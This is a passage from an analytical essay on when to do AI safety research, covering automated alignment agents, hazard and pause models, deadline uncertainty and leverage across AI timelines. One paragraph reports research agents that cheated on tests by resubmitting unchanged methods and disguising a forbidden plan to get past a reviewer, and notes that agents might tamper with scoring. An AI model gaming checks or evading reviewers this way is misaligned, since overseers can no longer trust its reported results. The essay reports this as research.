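The same experiment also shows how much the agents depended on earlier research. Almost all their methods for sycophancy (98%) built on a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature survey, the share of the possible improvement on sycophancy that the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. The agents also relied on people to choose and validate three to five tests for each fault, and agents that optimised for only one test found methods that didn't generalise.

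Early work also helped people check the results. A monitor based on a 2025 design searched the records of 1,601 attempts for signs of cheating. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring.

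Results are harder to check on problems where no test exists. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass unnoticed. The note *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* is sceptical of the common claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time". According to a remark published with it, language models are useful only for questions that one can almost answer already, because otherwise one cannot recognise a wrong answer.

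The distinction in that title is one way to state the disagreement. Suppose people's understanding of a problem is at level 1 when AIs start doing research on it, and the AIs can contribute 100. If the contributions add, doubling the early understanding raises the total from 101 to 102, which hardly matters. If they multiply, it raises the total from 100 to 200. Training methods for measurable faults look closer to the additive case, while tests, monitors and ways of judging research done by AIs look closer to the multiplicative one. The distinction also affects which unfinished agendas people can leave to AIs.

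Even very capable AI researchers may have to wait for experiments. The agents in the August study trained each model for about half an hour, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when an AI works for days, so detecting them reliably would take many long runs. This is the serial depth Ord describes, and more AI labour won't remove it. Forethought similarly argues that people would lose something by postponing all the work that would be useful later.

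### Gan's model of early and late research

The economist Li Gan puts both sides of the argument into one model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It covers the period from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows development. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which changes at the rate

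$$\dot{S} = \sigma(F)\,y(s) - d\,\dot{F}\,S$$

The yield $\sigma(F)$ is how much knowledge a month of research produces at a given level of capability. It can rise as better AI makes the research more productive. The factor $y(s)$ grows with $s$, the share of the developer's computing power that goes to safety, but with diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, raising the share from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The last term represents fading. As capability advances at the rate $\dot{F}$, some of what people learned about weaker models stops applying.

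Knowledge reduces the hazard, the chance per month of losing control of AI for good:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right] e^{-S}$$

The danger of operating a model of capability $F$ is $h(F)$, which lasts as long as the model is in use. The danger of advancing to a stronger model is $k(F)\dot{F}$, which stops during a pause. The factor $e^{-S}$ scales both down. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

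A small amount of extra research that doesn't slow development, like the team's, can protect only against the hazard still to come. Gan's scenario puts three quarters of the total hazard after month 15, because capability and danger both rise steeply near the end. Knowledge gained in month 15 is therefore still worth three quarters as much as the same knowledge gained at the start. This is a saturating curve, as described earlier, on which three months of lead time provides most of the value. Without fading, a month of research in month 15 is worth more than a month at the start if it produces over a third more knowledge. With fading, a smaller advantage is enough.

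Gan asks a different question, which is when to pause development and do safety research in the meantime. A pause leaves the current model running, so its exposure counts as a cost. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the extra knowledge still useful at date $u$ after an early pause at $t_1$ or a late one at $t_2$. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the hazard during each pause, $\lambda(u)$ the hazard without a pause and $T$ the end of the period. The late pause is better if

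$$\int_{t_2}^{T}\lambda(u)\left[e^{-z_1}-e^{-z_2}\right]du \;>\; \int_{t_1}^{t_2}\lambda(u)\left[1-e^{-z_1}\right]du + E_2 - E_1$$

The left side is the extra protection that the late pause gives from $t_2$ onwards. The right side combines the protection lost between the two dates and the added danger of standing still with a stronger model. Gan works this out for a 12-month pause in which the computing power normally used to advance capability goes to safety. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

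| Yield by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

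Tripling the yield isn't enough to justify a late pause unless early knowledge also fades. The bar is higher than for a single month of extra research because a year of concentrated research is a much larger addition. On the scenario's numbers, a year at the start already removes almost nine tenths of later hazard, so a higher yield can remove little more, and the delay leaves earlier months unprotected. Even with both effects, waiting for the best month gains only about three points.

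The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), also favours early research. It finds that a developer who takes computing power from customers for safety should take relatively more of it early, unless the productivity of safety research rises fast. This result comes partly from the assumption that learning depends on safety's share of computing power. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so if learning depended on the amount instead, the same share would produce more knowledge later, and the case for early research would be weaker.

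Many of the inputs are judgments. Gan takes the 18-month period and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The yield comes from the same example, in which strict safety rules lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to lower the risk that much. The timing of the hazard, its even split between operating and advancing models, the tripled yield and the fading by half are Gan's assumptions. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The best starting months in the table depend on how late the danger comes, but not on the overall level of risk.

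Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring productivity, but they measured test scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a chance of catastrophe.

### Bostrom's phases

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for late research. He divides safety research into phases by how quickly it progresses. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Phase 2 starts once developers have a system they could deploy. It begins with a "safety windfall", because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work.

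Phase 2 has four parts. Progress is very fast in Phase 2a, which lasts perhaps weeks to months, and still fast in Phase 2b, which lasts about a year. In Phase 2c it returns to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and in Phase 2d it becomes very slow. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system. In some, it is worth reaching Phase 2 sooner. The lengths and rates are assumptions. The calculation also counts only the interests of people alive today, for whom a long delay means dying before AI can transform medicine.

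Gan assumes that the yield of research depends on AI capability and never runs out at a given level, while Bostrom assumes that it jumps when the real system arrives and then declines. They also differ on the danger of waiting. In Gan's model, AI systems are hazardous for as long as they operate. Bostrom places the AI risk at deployment, so the main harm of a pause is that people keep dying of other causes, though he allows that the world might also become more dangerous around that time. Gan's assumption about hazard is closer to current practice, because developers already use new models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks.

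The windfall from the most productive phase comes only if somebody pauses before deployment. If competition forces immediate deployment, only the results from Phase 1 will be available. Even with a pause, early tools are needed, because researchers will want a working monitor before they let a dangerous system help them study it. The rushed monitor takes 15 months to build and install. If the team started when the system arrived and worked at today's speed, the monitor would miss all of Phase 2a and probably Phase 2b.

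## Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the premium on early arrival

Not knowing when the decisive moment will come can be a reason to hurry or a reason to save the money. The choice depends on how far the date when a result becomes usable is from the likely deadlines, and on how much each extra month of lead time adds to the result's value.

Unless stated otherwise, comparisons in this section keep the mean date of the decisive moment fixed while its spread grows. Economists have proved the general theorems used here. Their application to safety deadlines, along with any other step without a named source, is derived here from the definitions already given.

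Most of the derivations start from the premium the team should place on early arrival if it knew the date of the decisive moment. When the date is uncertain, the right premium is the average of these known-date premiums, weighted by the probability of each date. On a plot of the known-date premium against the date, spreading the possible dates out raises the average where the curve is convex (curving upwards like a bowl) and lowers it where the curve is concave (like an upturned bowl).

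### A deadline to beat

Let $v$ be the value of a result that arrives in time on a step curve, and $Q(U)$ the probability that the decisive moment, $D$, falls no earlier than the usable date $U$. The expected value is then $v\,Q(U)$, and making the result usable $m$ months sooner adds

$$v\,[Q(U-m) - Q(U)] = v \Pr(U-m \le D < U)$$

The premium is the result's value times the probability that the deadline falls between the earlier and later usable dates. In the team's original example, the monitor is worth 100 points and there is a 30% chance of a deadline in month 18, so the premium is 30 points.

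If the team knew the deadline, rushing would be worth 100 points for a deadline in month 18 and nothing for one in month 12 or month 36. When the deadline is uncertain, the premium is the probability-weighted average of these values, which is 30 points. Uncertainty therefore lowers the premium compared with a known deadline in month 18, but raises it compared with a known deadline at the mean date, month 26, when rushing would be worth nothing.

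For a one-month speed-up, the premium is roughly $v f(U)$, where $f(U)$ is the probability that the deadline falls in the month the team gains. So on a step curve, more spread raises or lowers the premium depending on whether it makes the deadline more or less likely to fall in that month.

### Widening a normal curve

Suppose the deadline follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $a = U - \mu$ be the distance from the mean to the usable date. Then

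$$f(U) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-a^2/2\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \sigma} = f(U)\,\frac{a^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^3}$$

The expression on the right is the rate at which $f(U)$ changes as the curve widens. It is positive only when $a^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, so more spread raises the premium only when the usable date is more than one standard deviation before or after the mean. This is because widening the curve moves probability from the middle to the tails.

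The table gives the probability that the deadline falls in the month gained.

| Distance from usable date to mean | Standard deviation 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 12 months | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 24 months | 0.002% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

If a result becomes usable 12 months after the mean date and the standard deviation is 6 months, the deadline has almost certainly passed by then, and finishing a month earlier raises the chance of being in time by 0.9 percentage points. Doubling the standard deviation to 12 months increases this gain to 2.0 points. Doubling the standard deviation again reduces the gain to 1.5 points, because the probability is spread over so many months that each gets less. At any given distance from the mean, the premium is highest when the standard deviation equals that distance.

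The premium on a six-month rush also rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. If the deadline is normally distributed with a mean of month 26, the premium is about 2 percentage points at a standard deviation of 2.5 months, 14 at 5 months, 17 at 10 months and 11 at 20 months. Rushing adds little when a team is almost sure of the date, because it can finish in time at its normal pace, or when it has no idea of the date, because the deadline is unlikely to fall in any particular six months.

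The premium depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and standard deviation. The team's original three dates and the normal curve both have a mean of about 26 months and a standard deviation of about 10, but the premium is 30 points with the three dates and 17 with the curve. The difference comes from the 30% probability that the team put on month 18, which falls inside the period it would gain.

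Pooling several candidates for the decisive event can make the normal curve even more misleading. Suppose automation and a law are equally likely to be decisive, and their dates follow normal curves centred on months 12 and 48, each with a standard deviation of 4 months. The pooled mean is month 30, and the pooled standard deviation is about 18 months. A single normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would give month 30 a probability of 2.2%. The actual probability is practically zero, because month 30 falls in the gap between the likely dates of the two events. A team would therefore gain practically nothing by moving its usable date from month 31 to month 30.

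### Dates with a long tail

A normal curve also allows dates in the past. If the mean deadline were nine months away and the standard deviation 24 months, more than a third of the probability would lie before today. Forecasters tend to use lopsided curves that start at the present and stretch far into the future. The AI Futures Project, for example, says its uncertainty about the automated coder has a long right tail.

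One convenient lopsided curve is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal curve. Its spread is a multiple of the median, so with a median of 24 months it might put 68% of the probability between 12 months (half the median) and 48 months (double). Repeating the derivation with the median held fixed gives a similar rule, that a little more spread raises the premium only if the usable date lies outside that 68% range.

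Months 15 and 21 are both inside it. If the team's range widened to between 6 and 96 months, the probability of a deadline in month 21 would fall from 2.7% to 1.4%. For a project that would be ready in a year or two, with a median deadline about two years away, greater uncertainty is a reason to value speed less. It is a reason to value speed more if the result would otherwise arrive very early or very late compared with the median, because a surprisingly near deadline becomes more likely in the first case, and in the second the deadline is more likely to be still ahead.

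### When extra lead time has value of its own

A month of speed can help in two ways. It may rescue a result that would have been late, and it may give people longer to use one that would have been in time anyway. Writing $V(L)$ for the value at lead time $L$ and $V'(L)$ for its slope, which is the marginal value of another month, the premium per month is

$$-\frac{dEV}{dU} = V(0)\,f(U) + \int_U^\infty V'(t-U)\,f(t)\,dt$$

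$V(0)$ is the value of a result that arrives exactly on the deadline, so $V(0)f(U)$ measures the rescues. The integral measures the gain from longer use, averaged over the deadlines that the result beats. It is zero on a step curve. If the curve instead rises smoothly from zero, $V(0)=0$ and only the integral remains.

This example uses the saturating curve $V(L) = 1 - e^{-0.1L}$ and gives late results no value. A full-value result scores 1 here instead of 100. The marginal value, $0.1e^{-0.1L}$, starts at 0.1 and shrinks by about a tenth with each month of lead. The mean lead time in the table is always 24 months.

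| Possible lead times | Expected value | Premium per month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months for certain | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 6 or 42 months, even odds | 0.72 | 0.028 |
| −6 or 54 months, even odds | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

The premium on early arrival is three times as large with an even chance of a 6-month or 42-month lead as with a certain lead of 24 months. Nearly all of the larger premium comes from the chance of a 6-month lead, when people are still learning to use the result and another month helps a lot. An extra month adds almost nothing at 42 months, but it adds very little at 24 months too, so the chance of a longer lead lowers the premium much less than the chance of a shorter one raises it.

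*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) studies people who must decide how much to save without knowing what they will earn later. They save more under uncertainty if the marginal utility of money is convex, meaning it falls steeply when they are poor and only gently when they are rich. Kimball used the term *prudence* for how strongly uncertainty moves someone to prepare, as distinct from risk aversion, which is how much they dislike uncertainty.

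Here, lead time takes the place of savings, and the date of the decisive moment takes the place of future income. An older theorem allows this substitution. As Kimball notes, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1971 that greater variability in an uncertain quantity raises the optimal level of an action whenever the action's marginal payoff is convex in that quantity. The action here is buying months of speed. If the marginal value of lead time were linear, greater uncertainty about the date would leave the premium unchanged, just as income risk leaves saving unchanged in Kimball's model when utility is quadratic.

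The table shows why the distinction between risk aversion and prudence matters. As the spread increases, expected value falls steadily, so a team would always prefer the certain lead. But the amount it would give up for extra speed rises at first and then falls sharply. A team therefore can't conclude that it should hurry just because it dislikes an uncertain deadline.

Kimball also showed how to measure prudence, using the index $-V'''/V''$, the rate at which the curvature of the value function fades. Multiplying the index by half the variance gives the certain loss that would affect the person's choice about as much as the uncertainty does. On the curve above, the index is 0.1 at every positive lead time. A standard deviation of 6 months has a variance of 36, so it should affect the team's choice about as much as learning that a fixed deadline will come 1.8 months sooner, which is a small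 correction. The correction grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 12 months would be equivalent to 7.2 months if the result could never be late.

In reality, a result could arrive after the decisive moment, and once that becomes likely, reasoning from prudence gives the wrong answer. The marginal value of lead time is convex only while lead time is positive. It is zero when the result is late and jumps to 0.1 at the deadline. If lead time is equally likely to be −6 or 54 months, another month can't save the result if the decisive moment comes early and is hardly needed if it comes late.

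The collapse is abrupt because the example has only two dates. If the lead time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 24 months, the premium changes gradually. It is 0.009 with no spread, 0.011 at a standard deviation of 6 months and 0.015 at 12 months. It peaks at a standard deviation of about 15 months, then falls to 0.013 at 24 months and 0.010 at 36 months. For a saturating curve with a comfortable average lead, moderate uncertainty is therefore a modest reason to hurry.

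Other curves respond differently. On an S-shaped curve, marginal value is concave around the steepest part, so a small spread there lowers the premium. Some results provide a steady benefit while the window stays open. For example, a monitor might catch about the same number of incidents every month until the decisive moment. In *Dynamic Optimization with Timing Risk*, Cottle Hunt and Caliendo (2024) survey methods for planning around an event of unknown date, and weight the payoff at each moment before the event by the chance that the event hasn't happened yet. With this weighting, having the monitor a month earlier is worth one month's benefit times $Q(U)$.

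If the mean deadline is 12 months after the usable date, that chance is 98% at a standard deviation of 6 months, 84% at 12 and 69% at 24, so spread lowers the premium. If the mean deadline comes before the usable date, spread raises it. (Diminishing returns to effort can also favour preparing for early deadlines, but that is a separate argument.)

### An unknown hazard rate

Some forecasts describe a risk by its hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next month given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance that the deadline is still ahead in month $U$ is $e^{-\lambda U}$. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains that such a chance works as a discount, so someone with a 60% chance of receiving a reward should value it at 60% of its worth. On a step curve, the premium per month is $v \lambda e^{-\lambda U}$, the result's value times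 the probability that the deadline falls in month $U$.

A higher rate has two opposite effects on this expression. It makes the deadline more likely to fall in any given month that the team reaches, and it makes the team less likely to reach that month in time. To find out what uncertainty about the rate does, one takes the second derivative with respect to $\lambda$:

$$\frac{d^2}{d\lambda^2}\left(\lambda e^{-\lambda U}\right) = U e^{-\lambda U}(\lambda U - 2)$$

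This is negative when $\lambda U$, the rate times the usable date, is below 2 and positive when it is above 2. So if the mean rate stays fixed, a small amount of uncertainty about the rate lowers the premium in the first case and raises it in the second.

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, which was then about 13 and a half months away. A constant rate of roughly 3% a month would produce the lower figure, and roughly 8% the higher one. Suppose that this arrival is the decisive moment and that the team considers the two rates equally likely, for a mean of 5.5%. The dividing line is then at month 36, or December 2029. Both versions of the monitor fall well before it, so not knowing the rate weakens the case for the rush.

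The rate itself may be unknown. Said describes Peter Sozou's 1998 proposal to give it an exponential distribution, in which low rates are more likely than high ones and no rate is ruled out. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out, averaging $e^{-\lambda U}$ over the right distribution of rates gives exactly $1/(1+kU)$. With Sozou's distribution, $k$ is the mean rate, and the premium per month becomes $vk/(1+kU)^2$.

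| Usable month | Rate known to be 5.5% | Even odds of 3% or 8% | Sozou's distribution, mean 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 36 | 0.76% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| 60 | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.30% |

The figures are the probability that the deadline falls in the month gained. For the full rush from month 21 to month 15, the premium is 12.3 percentage points with a known rate, 11.0 with even odds and 8.4 with Sozou's distribution. The rule for small amounts of uncertainty is not exact for Sozou's distribution, which is widely spread. Comparing its formula with the one for a known rate shows that uncertainty raises the premium once the rate times the date exceeds about 2.5, instead of 2.

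The reversal at late dates has a well-known counterpart in environmental economics. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when future interest rates are uncertain, one should value benefits centuries away by averaging the discount factors across scenarios instead of averaging the rates. High-rate scenarios shrink distant benefits to almost nothing, so low-rate scenarios make up more of the average the further away the benefits are, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

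The same happens to hazard rates. With even odds of 3% and 8%, the effective rate starts at 5.5%. If 15 months pass without the event, it falls to 4.6%, and after 60 months to 3.2%, because a long quiet period is good evidence for the lower rate. A result that can't be ready for five years is therefore useful mainly if the rate is low. In that case, there is still a meaningful chance that the event hasn't happened by month 60, so uncertainty raises the premium in that month.

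Some of this depends on holding the mean rate fixed, because uncertainty about the rate then lengthens the average wait. The average wait is 33 months at 3% and 12.5 months at 8%, which averages to 23 months, compared with 18 months at a known rate of 5.5%. Part of the fall in the premium therefore comes from the later deadline, and only part from uncertainty itself. If the team instead holds the average wait fixed and is slightly unsure of it, uncertainty lowers the premium when the usable date lies between about 0.6 and 3.4 times the average wait, and raises it outside that range. The general lesson still holds, but a team quoting one of these rules needs to say what it kept constant.

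Cottle Hunt and Caliendo point out that a constant rate is also only a special case, since the risk of many events changes over time. It seems to describe a law passed after an unexpected scandal reasonably well. It describes the automation of AI research less well, because that requires a series of advances and becomes more likely in a given month as they accumulate.

Their survey also covers events that may never happen. If the team thinks there might be no decisive moment, it should assign some probability to that. Putting 20% on "never" and reducing the probability of every date by a fifth lowers the premium by a fifth on a step or saturating curve. It raises the premium for a monitor that provides a steady monthly benefit, because the window is more likely to still be open when the monitor becomes usable.

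### A project that may finish late

The calculations so far treat the usable date as known, but in practice it is uncertain too. Value depends only on lead time, the gap between the usable date and the deadline, so uncertainty about either date widens the distribution of lead time. If the two dates are independent, their variances add. For example, a standard deviation of 12 months for the deadline and 5 months for the usable date gives 13 months for lead time. If lead time is normally distributed, the one-standard-deviation rule applies to the 13-month figure.

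The deadline and the team's finish date may well move together, because faster AI progress could bring the deadline forward and also help the team finish sooner. Lead time would then vary less than the sum of the two dates' variances implies.

An uncertain finish date can be an advantage. Suppose the hazard rate is known to be 5.5% a month, and the team can choose between a method that will certainly be usable in month 21 and one that is equally likely to be usable in month 9 or month 33. The mean date is the same, but the first method has a 32% chance of being in time and the second has a 39% chance, because finishing 12 months earlier raises the chance more than finishing 12 months later lowers it.

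*Decision making when things are only a matter of time* (Ebert, 2020) shows that the shape of the discount function determines such preferences in general, and extends Kimball's idea to the concept of prudent discounting. The standard theory of discounting implies that people prefer a random payment date to a certain one with the same mean, but they don't seem to choose this way. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studied choices in which a fixed prize is paid at a random date, and almost all the subjects in its experiment with real rewards violated the theory's prediction.

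The subjects may have had good reasons that the theory omits, such as wanting to make plans around the money. A team may have similar reasons if its staff or funder needs a dependable date. But if all that matters is finishing in time, preferring the reliable schedule can lower the team's chance of success.

### How much speed to buy

A team should pay to finish a month earlier if the expected gain exceeds the cost. On a step curve, this is true when the probability that the deadline falls in the month gained is greater than the cost divided by the value of a result that arrives in time.

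McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, applies the same test to a different problem. Suppose a local project will be approved if enough residents sign a petition, but nobody knows how many signatures are needed. A resident should sign if the project's value to them, multiplied by the chance that their signature makes the difference, exceeds the burden of signing. Similarly, finishing a safety result a month earlier makes the difference when the deadline falls within that month.

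McBride gives an example with five people. If the cost of contributing is 0.3 of the value and everyone knows that three contributions are needed, three people contribute. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, four people contribute, because the fourth contribution has a one-in-three chance of mattering. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each contribution has a one-in-five chance of mattering, and nobody contributes. When the cost is 0.15 of the value, the same increases in uncertainty raise the number of contributors from three to four to five.

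More uncertainty encourages people to contribute when contributing takes little effort relative to the prize, and can stop them altogether when it takes a lot. McBride's experiment with students weakly supported this prediction. Contributions often moved in the predicted direction, though not in every version of the game. The students didn't maximise their expected payoffs, but they were more willing to contribute when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive.

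Speeding up the monitor also stops being worthwhile when the range of possible deadlines is too wide. Suppose a monitor that arrives in time is worth $10 million, and finishing it a month sooner costs $400,000, or 4% of that. If the deadline is equally likely to fall in any month of a 20-month range, each month gained within that range adds 5 percentage points to the chance of arriving in time, so it is worth buying. Once the range is longer than 25 months, each month gained adds less than 4 points and costs more than it is worth.

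The cost of speed usually rises as a team uses up the easy ways to save time. Suppose the first month saved costs $150,000 and each further month costs $50,000 more than the one before. To estimate the gains, the team can use its pooled table of six candidates, which implies a 3.2% chance that the deadline falls between months 20 and 21, and a 3.7% chance for each of the five months before that.

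| New usable month | Cost of the extra month | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $150,000 | $317,000 |
| 19 | $200,000 | $367,000 |
| 18 | $250,000 | $367,000 |
| 17 | $300,000 | $367,000 |
| 16 | $350,000 | $367,000 |
| 15 | $400,000 | $367,000 |

The team should stop at month 16. Comparing only the normal pace with the full rush would miss this, because the full rush costs $1.65 million and gains $2.15 million, even though its sixth and last month loses $33,000. That loss is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. If the monitor were worth $11 million instead of $10 million, the sixth month would just pay for itself.

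Deciding on each month of speed separately can also make a team stop too soon. In the original example, with possible deadlines in months 12, 18 and 36, moving the monitor from month 21 to month 20 or 19 gains nothing, so a team that stopped at the first month that wasn't worth its cost would buy no speed. Yet reaching month 18 costs $600,000 in total and raises the chance of being in time by 30 percentage points, worth $3 million. The same problem arises with the saturating curve and even odds of −6 or 54 months of lead. The first month of speed is worth 0.0002, but a full year is worth 0.23 because it turns the late case into one with six months to spare.

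The rule of buying speed until another month costs more than it gains is therefore reliable only when the gain per month never rises faster than the cost. Otherwise, the team should compare every usable date it could reach and choose the one whose expected value exceeds its total cost by the most.

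## Weighting each scenario by how much extra work achieves in it

The monitor could be much more valuable if the decisive moment comes in month 18 than if it comes in month 36, but the calculations so far give it 100 points for beating either deadline. In month 18, few other safety tools may be ready, so one good monitor could help a lot. By month 36, the leading developers may all have monitors, and another might add little.

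Leverage measures this difference, and a planner who ignores it will put too much work into scenarios just because they are likely. Suppose a researcher gives an early scenario a probability of 20% and a late one 80%. A year of work aimed at the early scenario would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 percentage points if that scenario is real, while a year aimed at the late one would raise it by 0.01 points if that one is real. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 points for the early scenario and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points for the late one, so the researcher should work on the early scenario even though it is less likely.

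With several scenarios, each one's weight is its probability $p_i$ times its leverage $\ell_i$, divided by the total so that the weights add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j}$$

In the team's original example, suppose a monitor ready for month 18 improves the outcome three times as much as one ready for month 36. The slower version is still worth 50 points, but the rushed one is now worth 140, so the premium triples from 30 points to 90. The leverage of month 12 makes no difference because neither version is ready by then.

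### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt compared work for worlds where people face roughly human-level general AI within 20 years with work for worlds where they face it in 20 to 70 years. He valued a little extra work on either problem by multiplying the probability of facing that problem by the chance that the extra work would solve it.

That chance depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. Someone who can't say whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or 100,000 might treat every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If $a$ and $b$ are the least and the most that the problem could need, the chance that a total effort of $x$ is enough, and the amount that one more unit adds to it, are

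$$P(x) = \frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P'(x) = \frac{1}{x\,\ln(b/a)}$$

If a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra researcher-year adds 0.011 points on top of 1,000 years of work, but only 0.0011 points on top of 10,000. The marginal value of work is inversely proportional to total effort, including all the work people will do before they need the answer. The width of the range matters much less. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, the difference in width changes the comparison between them by only a factor of two.

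In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, extra work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Let $S$ stand for soon and $L$ for later. The relevance $n$ is how useful today's work will turn out to be, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness, and $r$ is the total effort on the problem by its deadline. The value of work on the early problem relative to the later one is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

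The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Total effort grows exponentially from the amount done so far, $h$, so raising $h$ by 1% today leaves the total 1% higher on every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline falls. Future effort therefore drops out of the comparison, and past effort takes its place:

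$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, for estimates of each ratio.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
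| Effort so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

In the direct model, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. These researchers thought AI was more than four times as likely to come later, but extra work on the early problem still came out about three times as valuable because far more effort would eventually go into the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes extra work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

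Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical one in the other. He also thought, more tentatively, that people were neglecting early scenarios. Part of his reason was that if someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will probably look close to zero in hindsight, and few people want to spend 20 years on work that will look like a mistake.

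The inputs don't support a firmer conclusion. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and there are only five estimates for each of the other ratios. In the direct model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Perhaps nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but Cotton-Barratt himself noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

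The effort ratio should use the expected value of 1 over total effort, which can be very different from 1 over the expected effort. Suppose the later problem will receive either 2 or 50 times as much effort as the early one, with even odds. The average of 1/2 and 1/50 is 0.26, so the later problem's value should be divided by just under 4, rather than by 26, the average of 2 and 50. Extra work achieves most when few other people are working on the problem, so uncertainty about how crowded a field will be raises the value of joining it. Since the distant future is harder to predict, this correction usually favours the later scenario.

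Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as up to 2035, which covers most of what forecasters now call short or medium timelines. Moving the cut-off would not change the structure of the models, as he pointed out, but it would require new estimates for every ratio.

### The case for short timelines

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Levin summarizes the arguments under two headings in *Timelines to what?* (2026), the post that proposed spreading decision importance across different years.

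One factor is neglectedness, the effect of $r$ in Cotton-Barratt's formula. If AI takes longer, many more people will work on the problem, including world leaders, and existing projects will have more time to produce results. The other factor is tractability. If AI comes soon, people can already guess which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. All of this is harder to predict for a distant scenario. Greenblatt adds that people may work better on a problem that feels immediate and concrete.

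Greenblatt also argues that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds, but leverage rises with risk only up to a point. If extra work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor slightly above one, the gain in the chance of success, $P$, is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is largest when $P$ is 50% and shrinks towards zero as $P$ approaches 0% or 100%. Someone who puts the chance of success at 60% in an early scenario and 90% in a late one will find 2.7 times as much leverage in the early one. Someone who puts the chances at 5% and 50% will find only about a fifth as much leverage in the early scenario as in the late one.

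Both people agree that the early scenario is riskier, yet they should work on different things. The early scenario's neglectedness may not change the pessimist's mind. If the late scenario will have received three times as much effort by its deadline as the early one will have by its own, the early scenario's leverage rises from a fifth of the late one's to a little over half. The pessimist would still choose the late scenario unless the early one was nearly twice as likely.

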